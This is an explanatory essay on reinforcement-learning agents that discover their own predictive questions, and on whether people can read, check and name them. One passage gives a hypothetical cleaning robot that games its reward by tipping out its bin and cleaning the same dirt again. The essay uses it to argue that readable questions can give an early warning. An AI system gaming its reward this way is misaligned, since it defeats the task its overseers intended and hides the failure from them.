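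In *Task-Oriented Slot-Based Cumulant Discovery in General Value Functions*, Michalski, Nath and colleagues (2024) stopped training the slots to redraw the image and used the meta-gradient to train them too. They reasoned that redrawing can waste slots on objects that don't matter to the main task. They also let the agent learn its discounts and used an error measure less sensitive to extreme values.

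The slots start out random, so the red object may be in slot 2 for one image and slot 4 for the next. Michalski and colleagues therefore match each cumulant to one of the agent's answers in whatever way makes the total prediction error smallest, which they found essential for stable learning. However, the matching doesn't check that an answer still refers to the same object, so a person who labels an answer "red object" would have to check that the label stays correct.

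They tested the new version in Collect Objects and Dynamic Obstacles, again with ten runs. It did about as well as an equally improved version that still redrew the image, and sometimes did better in Collect Objects. So the agent didn't need slots that describe whole objects. But keeping them barely hurt performance in these environments, which is encouraging for readability. The paper doesn't show pictures of the slots that the meta-gradient produced, so it is unclear whether they still matched objects.

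#### What is the question about the object?

Even if slots matched objects perfectly, we would know only which object a question is about, not what it predicts about that object. If a slot describes a door, the cumulant could be whether the door is open, how far left it appears in the image, or 0.3 times its width minus 0.7 times its brightness.

The maps of Collect Objects don't settle this either. An answer that is high near the red object could come from a cumulant that is 1 when the agent collects the object, or from one that rises as the agent gets closer. Researchers could tell the two apart by changing one property of the object at a time and seeing how the cumulant changes, which is fairly easy in a simulator.

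The design also makes it hard to express a relationship between two objects, such as whether a key is touching a door, because each cumulant has only one slot. An agent might need cumulants about such relationships.

### Weighted sums of named readings

Researchers can limit the formula that produces a cumulant instead of limiting what the cumulant can depend on. The simplest choice is a weighted sum of named readings, as in Frost Hollow, where most of the weight ended up on heat.

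If the policy and discount are fixed, the answer is also a weighted sum. Suppose a robot's cumulant is

0.9 × bump + 0.02 × motor current

The correct answer is then 0.9 times the prediction for future bumps plus 0.02 times the prediction for future current. A person who understands those two predictions can understand the combination if they also know the usual size of each reading. If the bump signal is 0 or 1 and the current is usually about 50, the current contributes about 1 on each step, more than the 0.9 from a bump, despite its much smaller weight.

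A cumulant becomes harder to describe as the number of readings grows. In Orra and colleagues' trading experiments, the market state for 30 stocks has 301 named numbers: the agent's cash and, for each stock, the number of shares held, the closing price and eight standard indicators. A cumulant with 301 different weights would be almost as hard to describe as a neural network. Training could penalise nonzero weights so that only a few remain. For example, a cumulant with only two nonzero weights, 1 on a stock's 30-day average price and −1 on its 60-day average, would measure whether the price has recently been rising.

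A weighted sum also can't represent some simple ideas. "The robot hit something while carrying a cup" is true only when both parts are true at once, and no weighted sum of "hit something" and "carrying a cup" equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other three cases. An engineer could add the combination as another named reading, but only after realising that it might matter.

The weights are no longer readable when the inputs are pixels. An 84 × 84 greyscale image has 7,056 pixels, and each weight applies to a position on the screen rather than an object, so different weights apply to a ball as it moves. A weighted sum could roughly measure whether a bright ball is on the left of a dark screen, but not whether it is touching a paddle that also moves. Limiting the questions to weighted sums therefore makes them less useful without making them much easier to read.

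### Short formulas and programs

A short formula can express more than a weighted sum. In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) searched for intrinsic rewards in this form. They built formulas from named inputs and a fixed list of mathematical and logical operations, then repeatedly mutated and recombined the ones that led to better performance.

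Sheikh and colleagues print one reward formula, from a game in which a helicopter avoids blocks. It uses 22 operations, whereas the neural networks of a competing method had 5,634 parameters. All its inputs have names, such as the helicopter's speed and its distance from the floor. But one step takes the tangent of the cosine of the distance to the next block, which has no obvious meaning. The researchers say they can't claim that the reward is interpretable, only that it is easier to analyse than a neural network.

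The rewards alone were also not always enough. Agents trained only on them mastered the helicopter game and another simple game but did badly on four simulated robot tasks. The full method, which also evolved policies directly, did much better on the robot tasks.

#### Turning a learned rule into a formula

Another approach, called symbolic distillation, is to train a neural network first and then look for a formula that imitates it. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with other ways of producing learning rules, including distilling a learned rule into another neural network and asking a language model to propose rules as code.

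| Method | Extra experience needed | Training time | Readability | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a neural network | High | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Distil into a network of the same size | None | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Distil into a smaller network | None | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Distil into a formula | None | Medium to slow | Medium | Bad |
| Language model proposes code | Low | Fast | Good | Medium |

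The researchers rated readability by their own judgement. They rated formulas below a language model's code because the formulas tend to contain many unexplained constants, while the language model's proposals come with descriptions in words.

The results depended strongly on the number of inputs. One learned rule limits how far each update changes the policy, and all its inputs come from two quantities. A formula imitated it with little or no loss of performance. Formulas performed poorly with a rule that had eight inputs and failed badly with a more complicated one, often becoming almost constant. The language model's version of the two-quantity rule did worse than the neural network on the training tasks but best on new ones. The language model, o3-mini, also failed on the more complicated rule, but it is a small model from early 2025, and newer models may do better. Goldie and colleagues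 produced each rule only once because of the cost, so some of these differences may be due to luck.

They also tested Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the rule whose predictions, y, have no assigned meaning. They didn't try to turn it into a formula, because it has 19 inputs at each step and they estimated that a formula covering 20 steps would need more than 380 variables. They didn't use the language model either, because it needs an existing algorithm to start from and they couldn't find a suitable one that used predictions like y. So neither readable method was practical for the rule in this comparison that had discovered its own predictions.

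A cumulant is simpler than a whole learning rule, so these methods might work better for questions. Images would still supply far too many inputs. Goldie and colleagues suggest using a neural network to compress the inputs before looking for a formula, but the formula would then use features that may have no names.

#### Letting language models write the questions

A language model could avoid this by writing a cumulant as code from the start. In Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson's *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), language models wrote entire learning rules as code, then mutated and combined the best ones over ten generations. After further tuning, the rules were competitive with standard algorithms.

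This took a lot of computation. Sygkounas and colleagues tested each new rule with 25 training runs, five in each of five environments, and each generation took about 30 hours on four A100 graphics chips. A search for questions written as code would also need a lot of computation. A meta-gradient can be used to adjust 128 questions during a single training run, but it can't be used to improve code, so each new version of the code would need its own training runs.

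### Keeping human-chosen questions for explanation

People can also write the questions themselves and design the agent so that the answers explain its choices. The agent in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) first predicts several human-chosen quantities for each action, then computes the action's value from those predictions alone. They are called "self-predictions" because they assume that the agent will keep following its own policy.

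Suppose a spacecraft is trying to land and its agent prefers the main engine to the left engine. These numbers are made up:

| Prediction | Main engine | Left engine | Weight | Contribution to the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a safe landing | 0.8 | 0.3 | 100 | +50 |
| Fuel used | 5 | 3 | −2 | −4 |

The main engine's value is 46 higher, because the prediction about landing contributes 50 in its favour and the prediction about fuel contributes 4 against it. Lin and colleagues shorten long explanations by giving only the smallest set of reasons in favour that outweighs all the reasons against, which here is the safer landing alone.

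These agents combine the predictions with a neural network, so the weights are not fixed. Each weight is the network's average slope along a straight line from one action's predictions to the other's. The contributions still add up to the difference in value between the two actions, apart from small numerical errors.

Using readable questions didn't reduce performance in tests with ten runs per agent. In Lunar Lander and CartPole, two standard control problems, the agents eventually did about as well as ordinary DQN agents. In Tug of War, a strategy game built in StarCraft II, an agent with 17 questions won nearly all its games. Most of these questions were about how much damage each type of unit would do to each base. An agent with the same network failed to learn when it wasn't trained to answer these questions, probably because it had to represent everything it knew with 17 numbers. An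 agent with 131 questions was less stable than the one with 17.

The explanations also exposed mistakes. In CartPole, the agent has to balance a pole on a cart without leaving the track. Near the right edge, it correctly moved left, and the explanation was about the edge. In the mirror-image situation near the left edge, it moved left again, and the explanation was about keeping the pole upright. The agent had apparently not learned how dangerous the left edge was. In Tug of War, an agent lost its bottom base because it expected too much from a later attack at the top.

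These explanations show which predictions led to a choice, but not why the agent made those predictions. People also have to choose the right quantities to ask about, because the agent may learn a worse policy if the questions leave out something it needs. Lin and colleagues argue that suitable quantities are often already available, which is true in many simulators but less so for a robot with only a camera.

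They left it to future work to test whether the explanations help users. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports a user study of explanations that describe an agent's policy by comparing it with a policy the user already knows. Complete descriptions of the policy were generally more effective than these comparisons when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. The study tested comparisons between policies rather than between two actions, but it suggests that researchers should test such explanations on people.

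The agent with object-based questions uses this design with discovered cumulants instead of human-chosen ones. But its action values also depend directly on an ordinary representation of the image, so the answers to its five questions might not explain its choices, even if people could name all five.

### Testing whether a question is readable

All of these methods make questions look more readable, and tests can measure how much they reduce an agent's performance. Showing that people understand the questions is harder. One way is to freeze the discovered questions, ask readers to name them, and see whether new agents learn as well from the named versions as from the originals.

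The test is stricter if the readers only describe each question in a sentence or two, and a programmer who has never seen the cumulants turns the descriptions into code. The researchers would then train five groups of new agents from scratch.

| Questions given to the new agents | Why include them |
|---|---|
| The frozen discovered questions | To measure how useful the originals are |
| The coded descriptions | To measure how much of that usefulness people captured |
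| Random questions | To check that the choice of questions matters |
| Questions from people who watched the game but never saw the cumulants | To check that the descriptions are better than ordinary guesses |
| None | To measure the benefit of having questions at all |

The random questions should match the discovered ones in number, discounts and typical cumulant size. If they do just as well, the test can't show whether the descriptions are right, because almost any questions would have worked. The guessed questions also matter, because someone who knows a game well might describe a cumulant wrongly and still come up with a useful question.

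If random questions do worse than the originals, a simple measure of success is

(described − random) / (discovered − random)

where each word stands for that group's average score. If the scores are 94, 70 and 100, the descriptions captured 24 / 30, or 80%, of the advantage over random questions.

The test would need more runs than most of these experiments have used. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. With three runs per group, as in Veeriah and colleagues' experiments, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 8 points, so a 6-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 30 runs per group, the standard error falls to about 2.6, and the same gap would probably be real.

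The separate programmer matters because a description can preserve information without being readable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a similar problem with networks that describe another network's internal activity in words. A second network might reconstruct the activity perfectly even if the words were a private code that no person could read. Similarly, a reader could "describe" a cumulant by copying out all its weights. A short description that another person can turn into a program avoids this.

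No one seems to have run this test on discovered predictive questions. The closest example is *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022), which created the two-quantity learning rule that Goldie and colleagues later used. The two quantities are how much an update has changed an action's probability and how much better the action was than expected. Lu and colleagues kept the number of inputs small partly so that they could analyse the result.

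They plotted the learned rule and noticed two main features. If an action seems bad and has already become much less likely, the rule pushes its probability back up a little, so the agent keeps trying it occasionally. If an action seems good, the rule becomes more cautious as its probability rises. The researchers wrote a two-line formula with these features and trained new agents with it. Over ten runs per environment, the formula matched the learned rule and beat PPO in most of the simulated robot tasks. The plots also showed sharp spikes, but adding these to the formula didn't help, so they were probably not important.

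This shows that people can sometimes read a learned function well enough to replace it. But a function of two quantities can be shown on a single plot, unlike a question network that takes images as input.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran a larger test in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They approximated part of a small language model with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. One language model wrote a short explanation of each feature, and another used the explanations to predict how active the features would be. When Paulo and Belrose replaced the real values with these predictions, the original model's performance fell about as much as if they had set that part's output to zero.

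The main problem was that the explanations fitted too many situations. They correctly identified inactive features only about 80% of the time. Even at 99%, they would have wrongly activated more than 300 features at once, compared with the 32 that should be active. Someone describing a cumulant could make the same mistake by looking only at moments when it is high. "An enemy is close" might fit all of those moments and also thousands of others when the cumulant is near zero, so readers need to see plenty of both high and near-zero moments.

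## Does letting optimization choose the questions defeat the purpose of predictive knowledge?

One might argue that an agent that discovers its own questions gives up what made predictive knowledge worth pursuing, even if it earns more reward. The argument is that researchers valued predictive knowledge because people can read it, and people can't read the questions agents discover for themselves.

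Whether this is right depends on what the researchers who started the programme wanted from predictions, and on what people lose when a question has no name.

### What predictive knowledge was for

*Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001), an early statement of the aims of predictive knowledge, argues that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it correct only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. One of its examples is chess. Many early chess programs contained human-written rules about which moves to make in which positions. As programmers added rules, the rules interacted unexpectedly, and the programs needed constant repair. Deep Blue instead searched through possible continuations to find which moves led to good positions, although people had still tuned the formula that scored those positions.

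Sutton applied the same reasoning to knowledge in general. If people have to find and fix the errors in a system's knowledge, the system can't grow beyond what people can monitor and understand. On this view, requiring every question to have a human name would again limit the system to what people can understand.

Three days earlier, Sutton (2001) had argued that the essential objective of AI is to make systems responsible for their own decisions and organisation. A system that works mainly because its designers had an insight into a particular problem doesn't meet this objective. Choosing what a robot should predict is often such an insight, so by this standard hand-written questions are a shortcoming that discovery helps to remove.

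Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, made a similar complaint about Cyc, a huge hand-built database of common sense. People had spent more than 900 person-years entering facts, which could conflict when nobody specified the context. For example, Dracula is a vampire, and vampires do not exist. A person knows that whether Dracula exists depends on whether we are talking about a novel, but Cyc had only the symbols. Koop attributed this brittleness partly to Cyc's dependence on human interpretation, and wanted knowledge that an agent could check and adjust without human interpretation.

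Koop did not object to people supplying some of the knowledge, as long as the agent could test it against experience. Both a hand-written question about a bump sensor and a learned question about a mixture of sensors meet this requirement.

White gives a practical reason for the same preference. If an agent can maintain its predictions without human intervention, its knowledge can grow with the available data and computing power. In later lecture slides, Sutton likewise describes AI's gradual move towards experience as a way to make AI more grounded, learnable and scalable.

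The clearest evidence is a footnote in which Ring notes that a list of requirements for representing knowledge omits, among other things, that people should be able to interpret the knowledge as symbols. Ring calls this desirable in a database built for people but not an immediate goal, because an agent doesn't need it to understand and navigate its world.

Yet Ring's own main example, a thought experiment, is quite readable. Its twelve layers of predictions start from pixels and touch and end with something like doorways, rooms and floor plans, and Ring points out that people can interpret this knowledge. But Ring chose every prediction, so the example doesn't show that predictions an agent chose would be equally clear.

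In the Horde paper, Sutton and colleagues recommend value functions for having an "explicit semantics". They mean that each question has a mathematically defined correct answer, and that an agent's estimate is accurate to the extent that it matches this answer. The phrase could be misread as a promise that people will understand the value functions. In one of their examples, a demon learns the concept "near an obstacle" as the probability of a high bump-sensor reading within a few seconds of random actions. A second demon uses this answer to predict whether the robot would be near an obstacle if it followed a wall to its end. The meaning, in their sense, is the probability, and the robot would learn the same thing without the words "near an obstacle", which are there to help the reader.

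Later work offers better support for the importance of readability. In *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022) present GVFs as a form of explainable AI and argue that people can see what a prediction is about by looking at its cumulant, discount and policy. But they describe the explainability of these systems as unexplored, eleven years after the Horde paper. If readability had been the main attraction, someone would probably have studied it sooner.

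So the main goals in the founding texts are meaning that comes from experience, checking by the agent itself, and independence from designers. Readability took almost no extra effort while people were writing the questions, and it is easily mistaken for a goal of the programme.

### Checking a question that has no name

A learned cumulant is a function that researchers can save and run on new data. To check the agent's answers, they would freeze the question network, the policy and anything else the cumulant depends on, such as the encoder. They would then let the agent act and compare its answers with what followed.

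Suppose that after one particular moment the next three cumulants are 0.2, −0.5 and 1.1. The discount is 0.9 after each of the first two steps and 0 after the third, which ends the sum. The total is

0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.81 × 1.1 = 0.641

If the agent's answer at that moment was 0.60, it was off by 0.041 on this occasion. The correct answer is an average over what might happen, so the researchers would need to repeat the comparison many times. If the discount never reached 0, they would also have to cut the sum off somewhere. With a constant discount of 0.9 and cumulants no larger than 1.57, as in Veeriah and colleagues' agent, stopping after 100 steps changes the total by at most about 0.0004.

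None of this requires anyone to know what the cumulant represents. The agent can run a similar check on its own experience, and temporal-difference learning already relies on a version of that check.

A statement can also be readable but very hard for a machine to check. In a note written the day before *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) gives the example "there is a book on the table". Even a small part of verifying it would involve everything the agent should see and feel as it picks up the book. A database that contains "birds have wings" has no senses to check that statement with.

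Unnamed predictions could also be useful as alarms. White tested a measure of surprise that rises when a prediction's recent errors are much larger than usual. A small wheeled robot had learned to predict its battery current while rotating. When White put a load on it, surprise about this prediction jumped, and the robot kept rotating until it had relearned the prediction and the measure fell below 0.2. Battery current has a name, but the measure uses only the prediction's errors, so it would work equally well for a cumulant that nobody could describe. (The question would have to stay fixed, because a change in the question could also set off the alarm.)

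However, an agent can compute a question that people don't understand. Kearney and colleagues call the cumulant, discount and policy "inherently interpretable", even though these don't explain a prediction in ordinary language. That description is reasonable when the cumulant is a sensor reading, but much less convincing when a neural network computes the cumulant from an image. In the same paper, they warn that the weights behind an answer stop being interpretable once the agent combines its inputs nonlinearly. This applies just as much to a question network.

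The table compares hand-written questions with two kinds of discovery. In the first, the agent learns cumulants and discounts. In the second, a learning rule such as DiscoRL produces the whole target for a prediction.

| | Hand-written questions | Learned cumulants and discounts | Learned targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the meaning come from the agent's experience? | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Can the agent check its answers? | Yes | Yes, while the question stays fixed | Only against targets that may depend on its own predictions |
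| Is the agent independent of its designers? | No | Partly | More so |
| Can people read the questions? | Usually | Sometimes | Probes have given only hints |

An agent that learns its own cumulants is only partly independent of people, because they still choose the main task, the number of questions and, in Veeriah and colleagues' method, the policy that every question assumes.

Replacing hand-written questions with learned cumulants therefore preserves most of the goals set out in the founding texts. Learning the targets as well sacrifices more of those goals, and reduced readability is only a secondary reason. The main reason is that when a target depends on the agent's own predictions, there may be no independent correct answer for those predictions to match.

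### Is a prediction still knowledge if the agent chose it for its usefulness?

Philosophers have traditionally held that a person knows something only if they believe it, it is true, and they have good grounds for believing it. Kearney and Pilarski apply the requirements of truth and good grounds to predictions. A prediction is true to the extent that it matches the discounted sum that follows. They argue that a prediction's accuracy alone can't provide good grounds for believing it.

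Part of their argument adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A driver passes through an area full of fake barns, which are just painted fronts, and happens to look at the only real one. The driver correctly believes it is a barn, but would have believed the same about any of the fakes. Whether the driver is reliable at recognising barns depends on whether we count only this barn, all those in the area or all those in the country.

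Predictions have the same problem. Suppose a robot's collision predictions have an average error of 0.01 across 900 positions in a corridor and 0.5 across 100 positions in a room with glass walls. The average error over all 1,000 positions is 0.059. Kearney and Pilarski point out that nothing in the world determines which set of situations is the right one to use.

Names therefore help people choose which situations to test, a use that the earlier check left out. Someone who knows that a prediction is about collisions can think of glass walls and test the robot near them. With only the cumulant's numbers, they could check the answer in any situation but would have little idea which situations to try. People can partly make up for this by testing many situations at random, though rare and dangerous ones are easy to miss.

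An agent can't predict everything, so it needs some way to choose its questions, and choosing them for their usefulness isn't wrong. A sailor learns the times of the tides because they are useful, and they are still knowledge. Ring lists usefulness to the agent as one of the requirements for knowledge, and calls it perhaps the most critical one for an agent with goals of its own.

Choosing questions by their usefulness would be a problem if the agent also judged its answers that way. A robot whose collision predictions are always 0.2 too high might brake earlier and have fewer accidents, but its predictions would still be false. Kearney moves partly in this direction by putting an agent's use of its predictions ahead of their accuracy and arguing against verification as the basis of truth. In practice, though, the discovery methods of both Kearney and Veeriah use usefulness to choose the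 questions and prediction errors to train the answers.

Auxiliary questions affect the encoder only through errors in the answers. If an answer were exactly right in every state, its errors would average zero and the question would stop changing the encoder in any consistent direction. A question may therefore be most useful while the agent's answers are still wrong, and the outer loop may change it before they become accurate. The agent would then have benefited from the question without ever learning to answer it accurately. Researchers could check how often this happens by measuring the answers' accuracy at several points in training.

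#### Do predictions mean anything on their own?

Kearney and Oxton (2019), in *Making Meaning*, raise a doubt that applies to every GVF, whoever wrote it. They draw on the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who analysed how signs gain meaning for their interpreters. In their version, meaning has three parts, which they call sensation, perception and generality.

Suppose a hiker sees smoke above a forest. Seeing the smoke is sensation, and connecting it with fire is perception. Concluding that the smoke comes from a campfire rather than a forest fire is generality, which means applying a broader concept to the particular case.

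A GVF has the first two parts. The agent's observations are sensation, and the estimate, which connects those observations with a future signal, is perception. But a GVF averages over all the agent's experience, so it can't represent that the robot has just hit the same wall it hit 10 and 100 steps ago. Kearney and Oxton conclude that predictions have no meaning independent of other processes. They suggest that an agent could supply the missing part by building a model that relates many predictions to one another.

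If they are right, letting an agent discover its own questions can't remove this kind of meaning, because hand-written predictions never had it. When an engineer writes a question about the time to the next wall, the engineer has the concept of a wall, while the robot has only a number that rises before its bump sensor reading does.

This conclusion depends on accepting Peirce's account. Kearney and Oxton acknowledge that some other accounts of meaning don't require generality, but reply that adopting one wouldn't help an agent reason about objects. Discovery in its present form wouldn't help either, because meta-gradients can change what each prediction is about but don't give the agent a way to represent that two of its experiences involved the same wall.

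### What would the questions reveal about the finished agent?

Even if every discovered question had a clear name, how well the names explained the agent's behaviour would depend on how the agent used the answers.

#### Answers that only shaped the encoder

Suppose someone reads a robot's auxiliary questions and finds one about the time until the next collision. The encoder then probably represents walls in some form. But the policy may put no weight on that part of the representation, in which case the question explains none of the robot's actions. If no question is about collisions, the encoder may still represent walls, because training on the main task alone can produce that representation.

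A named question is therefore best treated as a lead. Researchers could use a probe to look for information about walls in the encoder, remove it, and see whether the robot drives differently. They could do this without reading the questions, but the questions would help them decide where to look first.

#### Answers that are inputs to action

Names are most valuable when the policy uses the answers directly. Suppose a robot brakes whenever

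2 × (answer to question 7) − 1

is above 0. If the answer is 0.81, the result is 0.62 and the robot brakes. If a researcher replaces the answer with 0.1, the result is −0.8 and it doesn't. Anyone can run this experiment and learn that question 7 caused the braking. But only someone who knows what question 7 is about can say that the robot braked because it predicted a collision.

This explanation is still incomplete. Kearney and colleagues distinguish what a prediction is about from why the agent made it. The question specifies what the prediction is about, but the reason for a particular estimate lies in the features and weights that produced it. For example, in a building where the carpet always stops just before the wall, a robot might predict collisions from the edge of the carpet. People could read the robot's question without learning that its predictions rely on the carpet's edge and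 might fail on a wooden floor.

#### Answers that guided changes to the policy

A trained DiscoRL agent doesn't need its learned predictions to act, so reading them would help explain its training more than its current choices.

This matters less if an agent never stops learning, which is how researchers in this programme usually imagine it. Kearney describes predictive knowledge agents as having no separate phases for training, testing and use. Questions that shape such an agent's encoder or guide its policy continue to affect what it does, so people who could read them might be able to anticipate changes in its behaviour. For an agent whose weights no longer change, the same questions are mostly a record of how it developed.

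### What discovery could lose

People who work alongside a machine often want to see its predictions. In one of several experiments that Kearney and colleagues review, a person controlled a robotic third arm while vibrations on the person's own arm conveyed the machine's predictions of motor torque, a sign that the robotic arm was about to hit something. The vibrations helped the person position the robotic arm precisely. In a virtual-reality foraging task, people did better when sounds conveyed the machine's prediction of each object's value. In work on bionic limbs, participants consistently distrusted systems that acted on predictions the participants couldn't see.

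According to the review, these signals need not be in human terms, and a person could perhaps learn by experience what an unnamed signal means. But in the experiments, people benefited from seeing predictions about torque and the value of an object, which are both easy to name. We can't assume that they would benefit as much from seeing the answer to a question that nobody can describe.

People can also check a list of readable questions for gaps. An engineer reading a delivery robot's hand-written questions may notice that none is about stairs. If the questions were 128 unnamed cumulants instead, the engineer would have to think of stairs without help from the list, then test the robot near them.

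The loss could be most serious if the main task is badly specified. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for each gram of dirt it picks up. It might learn to earn more by tipping out its bin and cleaning up the same dirt again. A meta-gradient would favour questions that help with this, such as how much dirt will be on the floor after the bin tips over. A person who could read that question would have an early warning that something was wrong with the reward. If the question had no readable label, people might not notice the problem until they found dirt on the floor.

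Letting optimization choose the questions also loses the generality that predictive knowledge was supposed to have, and this arguably matters more to the original programme than the loss of readability. The demons in Horde covered many sensors and ways of behaving, and in the robot experiments Sutton and colleagues didn't give any one task priority. Koop thought an agent could treat reward as another sensation, or ignore it, when representing knowledge. In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney and colleagues say that models learned independently of the main task give an agent general knowledge it can apply to new problems.

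A meta-gradient works against this by adjusting every question to help with one main task. A robot that discovers its questions while learning to deliver mail is unlikely to learn how long its battery takes to charge, unless that affects the deliveries. If it gets a different job, it may have to discover new questions. Hand-written questions can also be narrow, but the engineer can choose to make them broad. Training on many tasks at once might reduce the problem for discovered questions, as it seems to have done for options.

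### Why the loss may be small

The alternative to discovered questions is often an ordinary neural network agent, whose encoder is at least as hard to read. Even if a discovered question turns out to be hard to read, it has a cumulant, a discount and a correct answer, which a hidden unit in that encoder lacks. Researchers can therefore run the question on recorded data, measure how accurate the agent's answer is and test a proposed name for the question.

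In large systems, people might not read hand-written questions either. White had a robot learn 2,500 predictions about 300 different ways of behaving. At ten minutes per prediction, a person would need more than 400 hours to read them all. Readable questions would still be useful at this scale, because someone could look up a particular one when the robot did something strange. But people could not have a working understanding of everything the robot was predicting, which is close to the limit Sutton warned about in 2001.

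Also, no one has established that people can't read discovered questions. In small environments, researchers could put most of the questions they examined into words, but hardly anyone has tried this in large environments.

An engineer can also give people readable predictions without restricting what the agent discovers. The engineer would write a few extra questions, about collisions or battery charge for example, and train their answers on the encoder's features without letting these predictions change the encoder or affect the policy. The agent would learn and behave exactly as it would have without them. Since White's robot could learn thousands of predictions in parallel, a few dozen more should add little computation.

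These extra predictions would rely on the encoder's features, so they might be poor if the encoder had discarded information that the main task didn't need. They could still warn a person nearby that the robot was about to hit a wall, even if none of the agent's own questions had a name, but they wouldn't explain why it was driving towards the wall.
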